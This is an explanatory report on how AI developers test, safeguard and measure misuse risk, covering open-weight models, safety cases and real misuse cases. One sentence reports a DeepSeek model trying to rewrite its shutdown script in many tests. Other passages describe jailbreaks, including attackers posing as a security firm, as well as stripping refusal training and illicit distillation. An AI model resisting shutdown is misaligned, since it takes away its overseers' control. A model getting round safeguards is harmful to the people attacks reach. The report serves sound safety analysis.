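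State law adds little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for managing them. Under the California law, the largest developers also report to the state on these risks, normally every three months, but the reports aren't public. According to a commentator quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face incident apparently would not have been reportable under either law. An Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028, but only of whether a company follows its own plan.

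California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges a "loss of control" and a culture of putting growth ahead of safety, and wants a court to order safeguards. No court has yet tested these claims, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records that METR and the other assessors have no power to demand.

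## Open-weight models and rivals with the same capability

A developer can monitor or stop a model only while it runs on the developer's own computers. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see requests, suspend a user or fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

Classifiers usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers, so they do not come with the downloaded weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but users can leave it out. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can train the model further until it stops refusing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails "trivial to remove". The licence can forbid misuse but is unlikely to deter someone planning a mass killing.

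Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, evaluated a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of tests without the online filters and 12 percent with them. Someone running the model from downloaded weights should expect a rate closer to 40 percent.

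A flag is therefore most useful before the weights are public. If a developer discovers a danger in a hosted model after launch, it can add a classifier or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies kept circulating. A late flag on an open-weight model can still warn defenders and influence the developer's next release.

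### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had to estimate how dangerous they could become if an attacker modified them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

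For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles that require finding and exploiting a weakness.

OpenAI tested whether an attacker could modify the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach OpenAI's High threshold. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached it, even after training with OpenAI's own advanced tools. The modified model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below High in both areas.

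OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It added training material on correcting faulty laboratory procedures, tested that skill with new questions, and clarified its assumptions about an attacker's budget. The budget matters because a group that can afford only a little training may get much less capability from the model than OpenAI did.

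OpenAI's test was demanding in this respect, since few attackers have the company's expertise or equipment. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because a model can do worse than o3 and still be fairly close to the High threshold. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had justified its flag on ChatGPT agent by saying that its previous models were already close to that threshold.

The estimate also depends on the methods available in 2025. Attackers can apply newer training methods to gpt-oss as long as copies exist. This matters less if stronger open models appear, because attackers would then have little reason to use gpt-oss.

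The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Every developer can truthfully argue that its own release adds little, while the total keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raise the best available capability by 3 percent, the combined increase is

1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.34,

or about 34 percent. A developer that looks only at its own small step would approve all ten. OpenAI's separate test against the High threshold guards against this, because that threshold does not move when a rival publishes a stronger model.

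### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering the training data is one of the few mitigations that remain in place after someone downloads a model. Before training, the developer removes documents that teach dangerous skills, such as how to make a virus more harmful. An attacker who gets the model to stop refusing then gains much less, because the model never learned the material. The attacker still has to find it and teach it to the model.

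In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material on biological threats from training data, trained several models from scratch, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after the main training had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of training meant to undo them. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

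The main limit is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right scientific papers can paste them in. Filtering probably does more to stop a beginner who doesn't know what to look for, although a model with web search may find some of the missing material.

The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b. A larger model might be better at inferring the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data. The study also measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

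OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss. This may partly explain why malicious fine-tuning did not bring the model up to High, but OpenAI would have needed an unfiltered version to measure how much the filtering helped.

Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write and repair software. Alibaba and Tencent have still released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. That protection will last only if users cannot easily train those capabilities back into the models.

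### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which models people may download. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, but it now approves downloads separately from its hosted service, so it can offer a model on its website without making it available to download.

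DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed-weight models. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the company sets the level separately for each kind of risk, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still face the strictest rules if it is unusually good at hacking. The conditions below come from 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

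| Level | Capability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek's standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line"; mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; a test without the online filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
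| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; committee approval |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company will not release a model if the risk remaining after mitigation is unacceptable.

DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish with the online filters switched off, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The tested model will be much closer to what people download than the version on the website is. But if DeepSeek only removes the filters, the test will be easier to pass than one that uses OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, because the model will still have its refusal training. It might decline dangerous requests in the test but answer them after an attacker has retrained it.

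The policy also distinguishes between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. 刘 gives the example of a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to. Good tendencies are weaker evidence of safety in a downloadable model than in a hosted one, because a user can often change a model's behaviour with far less training than it takes to teach it a new ability.

#### What the levels leave out

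DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 70, and DeepSeek's new model scores 55. The new model is at L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is just as dangerous as before.

The reason is that DeepSeek's model gives attackers little extra help if they can already download something stronger. But a model can also stay below L3 because closed models keep improving. By the time DeepSeek's model matches a closed model that its developer flagged six months earlier, the best closed models may have improved further, and DeepSeek's model would only be at L2.

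CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far behind they are. DeepSeek's policy partly does this. Its red-line analysis applies from L2 upwards, and evaluators must record both what a model adds to the total risk and what it adds on its own.

The red lines are vague. According to the Bulgarian article, they rest mainly on expert judgment. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek will publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release, so outsiders would see its conclusion but might not be able to tell how close the decision was.

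DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek says the teams that evaluate models are independent of those that release them. But management and product staff sit on the committee alongside security and legal staff, so commercial pressure may still affect its decisions.

DeepSeek has not yet had to show that it would give up an important release. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that the policy does not name any model the company will withhold. It is also unknown how DeepSeek's test without filters compares with a serious attempt to modify the model, or how large a safety margin the committee would accept.

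DeepSeek's earlier record gives little reason to trust that it will follow the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade for safety, along with xAI and the French company Mistral. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October that only 3.6 percent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results. Both assessments predate the new policy, which would be a clear improvement if DeepSeek follows it.

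### When a refused attacker tries another model

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker may turn to another. This is called displacement, and it can cancel much of the benefit of a safeguard, even one that works well on the model it protects.

Attackers could also switch to a hosted model instead of an open-weight one. Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests, so an informed attacker would have had little reason to keep trying Claude if Grok was capable enough for their purpose. But the company hosting the other model could still detect the attacker and close their account.

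A capable open-weight model gives him a more lasting alternative. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model came out on July 16, 2026, and topped one leaderboard for front-end web programming. Moonshot published the full weights on July 27. Outsiders could have looked for dangers during the 11 days in between, while Moonshot still controlled access, although a serious biology trial takes much longer.

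Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes open models as competitors that are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models and that customers can run themselves. These advantages could also attract someone whose request a closed model has refused.

Not every attacker will switch to another model when one refuses. A casual user may simply give up. Some attackers won't know which model is good enough, and others will lack the skill or money to run a large model themselves. Renting computers to run one may also leave records with the rental company. Skilled and patient attackers are therefore the most likely to switch.

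Even an attacker who switches models may end up with a weaker one, in which case the safeguard has still reduced the help he gets by the difference between the two. That difference lasts until other developers catch up.

### How quickly other models catch up

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the overall gap at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

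Another closed model can catch up even sooner. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated network attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so within about a month. Even if Anthropic kept its own model from the public, a rival would still soon have the same ability.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. If the lag for Chinese models on cyber tasks applied to its hacking ability, Chinese models with similar ability would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. This projection is rough because a developer may match a leading model on standard tests without matching its ability to carry out a long attack. The gap in biology may also be quite different from the gap in hacking.

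Danger can also rise while the gap stays the same. Suppose that in January a closed model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a weapon, and that open models are four months behind. From May, attackers can use an open model that is good enough, and the closed models' continuing four-month lead no longer helps.

### What a few months are worth

One could conclude from these figures that mitigating a single model achieves little. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival developer next month or from an open model in four months, a refusal today may only postpone the attack. An attacker whose project takes six months anyway might accept a four-month wait.

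But the argument holds only if an equally capable alternative is easier to misuse. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one test, but attackers would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it. If every leading closed model is well protected, attackers have to wait until an open-weight model is as capable.

The benefit of protecting one model depends on what other developers do. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and only two protect them well. An informed attacker will use the third, so the other two companies' safeguards do little to stop him. If the third company also protects its model well, all three companies' safeguards become more useful. This is a reason for industry-wide standards. It is a much weaker reason for a company to drop its own safeguards, because doing so would also make the other companies' safeguards less effective.

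Another conclusion is that even a few months help if defenders use them. As with restricted access, this argument is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Four months is longer than the usual 90-day disclosure period for software flaws.

Defenders have used the time unevenly. Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly. But by November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them through Project Glasswing and Anthropic's related work. Seven months is also the upper end of the measured gap for Chinese models.

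But a delay can help more than once. As long as the best closed models stay ahead, a company with access to them can check each new version of its software for flaws before attackers have an open model that is equally good at finding them. This helps least with old software that nobody is paid to maintain.

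## Estimating how much harm a mitigation prevents

A delay or a classifier is justified only if it prevents enough harm. Nobody can count attacks that never happened, but a developer can estimate the number from how many people try, how often they succeed, and how much time the safeguards add to their attempts.

### Attempts, time and the chance of success

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts in one model to show how a developer could argue, with numbers, that the safeguards on a hosted model keep risk below a set level. It considers attackers with little experience in the field and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt when one of them spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

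| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| f(t) | How attackers' time is distributed: many may give up after weeks, a few may go on for months | Expert judgment |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Expert judgment |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
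| Q | Requests an attacker makes per week with the unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Safeguard evaluation |

If the developer releases no assistant, the yearly risk is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers spend each amount of time. Multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successful attacks in a year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected annual damage.

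In the paper, this formula has p_pre where it should have p_none. This must be a slip, because the paper defines R(none) as the risk without an assistant. With p_pre, the baseline would be the risk from an unguarded model, and any safeguard that slowed attackers down would make the release appear to reduce risk below the level with no AI.

The risk with the safeguarded model has the same form:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

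Clymer and colleagues obtain p_post by assuming that safeguards do only one thing to an attacker, which is to slow him down:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who makes 10 requests a week gets through 60 in six weeks with an unguarded model. If getting those 60 requests past the safeguards takes him another six weeks, he has made the same progress by week 12 as he would have made by week 6 without safeguards. His chance of success at week 12 is therefore the unguarded model's figure for week 6.

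The model's final output is

U = R(post) − R(none),

the risk that the safeguarded model still adds. A developer would compare U with the level of risk it has decided to accept. The harm that the safeguards prevent is a different quantity, R(pre) − R(post), where R(pre) uses the success curve for the unguarded model.

To measure E(r), the developer pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests answered and times the work. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester and adds to their recorded time instead, because a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team finds out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts.

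### The month allowed for repairs

Safeguards that work at release can fail later, when far more people are trying to break them. In the safety case, the developer therefore keeps testing after release and looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. If it predicts that risk will exceed the accepted level, it has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they tested it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly disabled all the safeguards. They then tracked how often attacks succeeded. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the accepted level because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that acted within a month would have been in time.

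This result depends on attacks being slow. If a jailbroken model could help someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too long, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try to cause harm. That assumption is doubtful for a jailbreak that spreads online, since it could tempt people who would never have looked for one.

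The developer also has to be able to respond within the month. Anthropic thought a fundamental weakness in its classifiers could take months to repair. If a repair took that long, the developer would have to restrict a product that people are paying for, and the calculation assumes it would.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can set each one cautiously enough to avoid understating the risk. The attempt rate and the damage matter most because they multiply everything else. If the experts overestimate attempts by a factor of ten, they overestimate both the risk and the benefit of the safeguards by the same factor, and better safeguard tests don't correct this error.

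The attempt rate is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how conflicts other than wars between great powers could affect terrorism, and similarly divides expected harm into attempts, success rate and severity. It concludes that more such conflicts would probably increase the expected harm, and that all three parts could rise together. Its ratings are phrases such as "realistic possibility", which can't be multiplied to estimate a number of attacks but don't suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

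Another important assumption is that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. A good assistant can also make success possible for a novice by pointing out a mistake he would never find alone, or change D by suggesting a more damaging attack.

The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. A sensible attacker would save his jailbreaks for the few questions he can't answer elsewhere, so he would lose less time than the tests suggest. He could also stop using the AI. The formula leaves out this option, so it can give an attacker who wastes 11 of his 12 weeks on jailbreaks a lower chance of success than he would have had without AI. A developer can fix this by never letting p_post fall below p_none.

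Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, useful mainly because having no model is worse. They also warn that choosing the most cautious value for every input could lead developers to "cry wolf". According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers are exploring structured ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests, but this work is at an early stage.

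### An example with numbers

Suppose 50 people a year each spend 12 weeks on an attack. Because they all spend the same amount of time, the integral reduces to the chance of success at week 12. All the figures are invented.

| What attackers use | Chance of success | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 0.5 |
| The unguarded model | 5% | 2.5 |
| The safeguarded model, which costs them 6 of the 12 weeks | 2% | 1.0 |
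| An open-weight substitute | 4% | 2.0 |

If attackers have no substitute, the safeguards prevent 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 successful attacks a year. The safeguarded model still adds 0.5 a year compared with a world without the model.

The AI Security Institute's experts broke the safeguards on some of the best-protected models within hours. A six-week delay is therefore realistic only if novices are far slower than those experts, or if repairs to the safeguards keep forcing novices to start again.

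Now suppose attackers can download an open-weight model that gives them a 4 percent chance of success. That is better than their chance with the safeguarded model, so they all switch, and 2.0 attacks succeed. The safeguards then prevent only 0.5 attacks. If half of the attackers switch and the rest don't know about the open-weight model, the average chance is 3 percent and the safeguards prevent 1.0.

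Such substitutes are easy to find, though most are probably too weak for a serious attack. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that searching Hugging Face with the right keywords turns up 15,000 models that users have "uncensored" by training away their refusals. He also estimates that modifying an open model this way costs at most a few thousand dollars.

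The calculation has assumed so far that the developer knows the model is dangerous and acts on it. If tests detect the danger 80 percent of the time and the company acts on 90 percent of its flags, the expected benefit with a substitute available is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36

attacks a year. This assumes that an unflagged model would have had no safeguards.

In this example, perfect tests would raise the benefit from 0.36 to 0.45, and removing the substitute would raise it to 1.08. Other numbers could change the order, but a developer that measures only its own tests and safeguards will miss the loss from substitutes, which may be the largest.

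Measures outside the model can also help. Clymer and colleagues leave these out of their safety case but explain how they would fit into the formula. Better preparation for an attack lowers D, and more secure infrastructure lowers the chance of success with or without AI. If all attackers use the open-weight model and better preparation halves the damage from each success, it prevents as much damage as stopping one of the two attacks, which is twice what the safeguards prevent. Better preparation also works no matter which model an attacker chooses.

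The example's numbers are almost certainly too high for biological weapons, because they imply that novices without AI would succeed about once every two years. Casper notes that there has been no major biological or chemical terrorism incident involving AI. A more realistic calculation would use fewer attempts, a lower chance of success, or both, and the expected number of attacks averted would be much smaller. The benefit could still be large if one successful attack would kill thousands of people.

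### Records of real misuse

Cases that developers have caught are a check on these assumptions, because they involve real attackers and real safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a large espionage campaign. It disclosed the campaign on November 13 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

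The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself. The attackers got around its refusals by pretending to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests.

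Anthropic appears not to have flagged the model for hacking, even though the company's evaluations had shown models' hacking ability doubling in six months. The flags from 2025 that Bengio and colleagues describe all concerned biological or chemical weapons, and the classifiers that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 covered only biological ones. The attackers therefore faced only the general safeguards.

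Those safeguards deserve some credit, because although refusal training failed, Anthropic found the campaign through monitoring and ended it. The harm prevented is the harm the group would have gone on to do with Claude, minus the harm it later did by other means. Losing a tool that had carried out most of the campaign must have slowed the group down, at least for a while. But a state-sponsored group can also use human hackers or another company's model, and monitoring came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into.

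#### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has since described many more cases. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and misuse of biology. The operations used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one case involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model. That case was an attempt at illicit distillation, which means secretly collecting a model's answers to train another model.

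This is what one would expect if stronger safeguards and restricted access kept attackers away from the most capable models. But Fable was available to the public for only a little over two of those nine months, and Mythos only to selected organisations. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases for the report, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The report would also omit any misuse of Fable that nobody detected.

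Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives a more direct example of a working safeguard's effect. It reports that Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of trying to extract Fable's hacking abilities through distillation, then moving to Claude Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences too hard to break.

If the account is accurate, Fable's safeguards worked, and their benefit was the difference between what Zhipu could have learned from Fable and what it learned from Opus 4.6, an older model from the same developer. A developer can't do much about a rival's open-weight model, but it can strengthen the safeguards on its own older models when it strengthens those on its newest one.

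Terrorist groups have also used AI, mostly for conventional attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes the researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks, and that AI had helped it learn to turn drones into weapons. In Yemen, the Houthis reportedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket.

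Juelich found no case that had reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks developers worry about most. Her evidence comes from former members' memories, so it can't show how many more people died because the group had AI. But companies' capability flags mostly leave out these kinds of danger. A contributor to Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In the model, a much higher attempt rate could make up for a smaller D.

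#### What bans achieve

Developers often report how many accounts they have banned or linked to misuse, but this number can be a poor measure of the harm prevented. In one distillation case, Anthropic linked Alibaba to more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, according to Infobae. If those accounts carried all of the traffic, they averaged about 43,000 exchanges each. Closing them may have stopped much further copying, but Alibaba had already collected a large amount of material.

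Bans are also slow. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* reports an estimate by the newspaper Vedomosti, based on the documents for Anthropic's planned share offering. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic may have earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, or 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, from people who broke its rules by reselling access to Claude or using it in countries where it isn't offered. Anthropic said that finding and blocking such users takes time.

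Most of these people were probably not dangerous. But someone planning an attack could exploit the same delay, and the relevant figure in that case is how much help the attacker got before the ban. Developers could publish the typical time between an account's first dangerous request and its closure, and how many banned users they later found on new accounts. Both figures would be more useful than the total number of bans.

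### Why blocked requests and quiet years don't measure benefit

Like a count of bans, a classifier's count of blocked requests is a poor measure of the harm prevented. One person may try the same question a hundred times, and many blocked users are scientists or just curious. In OpenAI's test of difficult biology conversations, about a third of what its monitor flagged as dangerous was harmless.

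The number of blocked requests can even move in the wrong direction. If a classifier becomes so good that attackers stop trying, it will block fewer requests while preventing more harm. If a model becomes known as easy to jailbreak, more attackers will come, and both blocks and successful attacks may rise.

When serious attempts are rare, a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that safeguards work. Suppose one person a year makes a serious attempt, with a 5 percent chance of success if the model has no safeguards and a 2 percent chance if it does. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is then 95 percent without safeguards and 98 percent with them, so such a year is only 1.03 times as likely with safeguards. It would take about 96 of these years in a row before the record was 20 times as likely with working safeguards as without them.

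The same calculation applies to people who think the danger is exaggerated. Even if an unguarded model had made attacks five times as likely to succeed, a year without a successful attack would be almost as likely as if AI had made no difference. The past is a particularly poor guide when models keep improving. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios, then combine them with quantitative estimates. This could add dangers that an analyst would otherwise leave out, but the estimates would still be judgments.

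Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but the harm may come first if governments wait for conclusive data.

### Studies that could measure the benefit

Developers can measure some of the model's inputs without waiting for an attack. For example, a developer could repeat the novice trial by Hong and colleagues with a third group that uses the AI model with all its safeguards on. Comparing this group with the one that used the AI model with its classifiers off would give a direct estimate of how much the safeguards reduce success at a harmless version of the task.

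Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one by Hong and colleagues, which had 153 participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success from 5 to 2 percent at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 585 people in each of three groups, or roughly 1,750 in total. A trial with an easier task and higher success rates would need fewer people, but the task would be less like a real attack.

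#### Releasing safeguards in stages

Developers often release a model to some users before others. They could learn much more from this if they chose the groups at random. For example, a company with a new classifier could switch it on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts one month and for the other half the next, then compare confirmed misuse between the two groups during the first month. All accounts would keep the existing safeguards, so the experiment wouldn't give anyone an unguarded model.

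The researchers would have to judge cases the same way in both groups. If the new classifier also reports suspicious users, the researchers will find more misuse in the group that has it, and the classifier may look harmful. To avoid this, investigators could review a random sample of conversations from both groups without knowing which accounts had the classifier.

This could work for common kinds of misuse. If 10 in every 100,000 accounts are involved in serious fraud or hacking and the classifier cuts that to 5, a company needs about 470,000 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and the largest AI products have hundreds of millions of users. But if only one account in a billion belongs to someone who would cause a catastrophe, detecting the same halving would take about 47 billion accounts in each group, more than the number of people on Earth.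 For the worst harms, a staged release can measure only the classifier's effect on earlier steps, such as how often users get dangerous answers.

Attackers can also move between groups. Someone blocked by the new classifier can open another account, which may be assigned to the group without it. Researchers would then count that attacker as stopped in the first group and add the misuse to the second group's total, and both errors would make the classifier look more effective than it is.

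#### Comparing flagged and unflagged models

To estimate how much misuse new safeguards prevent, evaluators can compare the change in misuse on a flagged model that gets them with the change on a similar unflagged model that doesn't. Comparing only the amount of misuse on each model would be misleading, because flagged models are more capable and may attract more serious attackers. Suppose confirmed cases fall from 20 to 8 a month on the flagged model and from 18 to 15 on the unflagged one. The flagged model's drop of 12 is 9 larger than the other's drop of 3, so the safeguards prevent an estimated 9 cases a month.

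Displacement can distort this estimate too. If 3 of the 15 cases on the unflagged model involve people who switched from the flagged one, the unflagged model would otherwise have fallen to 12, a drop of 6. The safeguards then reduced misuse of the flagged model by only 6 cases, 3 of which moved to the unflagged model. The net benefit is 3 cases a month, a third of the original estimate. Developers would need to share information about banned users to measure how often attackers switch models.

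Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would have been good models to compare, since only Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards. Anthropic could check whether attempts to misuse biology declined on Opus 4 after it updated the classifiers, and whether they rose on Sonnet 4 at the same time. But two models are too few to support a general conclusion, and such attempts may be rare on both.

#### Forecasts fixed in advance

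After an attack, people on every side of the debate can explain it, but a forecast published beforehand makes this harder. On October 15, 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, including Juelich, published nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI might happen. Their paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, is named after an exercise in which people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out the likely causes.

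They define a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack will probably involve biology, chemistry or hacking. He also expects it to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. He reasons that a developer can make a hosted model very secure, though not perfectly so, by using every available safeguard.

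His expectation about the type of model is more useful for judging safeguards. If the first major attack involves a well-protected model, that will count against the idea that the best current safeguards are strong enough. An attack involving a poorly protected model will be weaker evidence that safeguards work than it seems, because such models are common. Suppose an attack would involve a poorly protected or open model 90 percent of the time if good safeguards work, and 40 percent of the time if they make no difference. Seeing his prediction come true would then raise the odds that they work, rather than make no difference, by a factor of only 2.25.

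The prediction is also only about where an attack will come from, so it doesn't measure how many attacks the safeguards prevented. It could come true even if every attacker switched to an open-weight model and the safeguards on hosted models prevented no attacks.

Other forecasts deal with the amount of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the chance of an AI harm event, future losses from cybercrime, and the date when a major government will restrict the release of a model. If cybercrime losses turn out far lower than they predicted, mitigations might be one reason, but better software or an overly pessimistic panel might also explain the difference.

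Forecasters could help more if developers asked them before each release how much misuse they expect with the planned safeguards and how much without them. The difference would be an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards prevent, and nobody could adjust it afterwards. Only the forecast for the option the developer chose could be checked, but if a group's forecasts for chosen options proved accurate over many releases, that would be some reason to trust its estimates for the other options.

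Developers can also publish forecasts for the inputs to their own risk estimates, such as how long the public will take to find a universal jailbreak and how quickly the developer will fix it. The outcomes would be known within months. Anthropic came close to doing this in 2025, when it estimated the share of days on which the public could find a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4. If it published the actual share, outsiders could replace one of the guesses in the risk estimate with a measurement.
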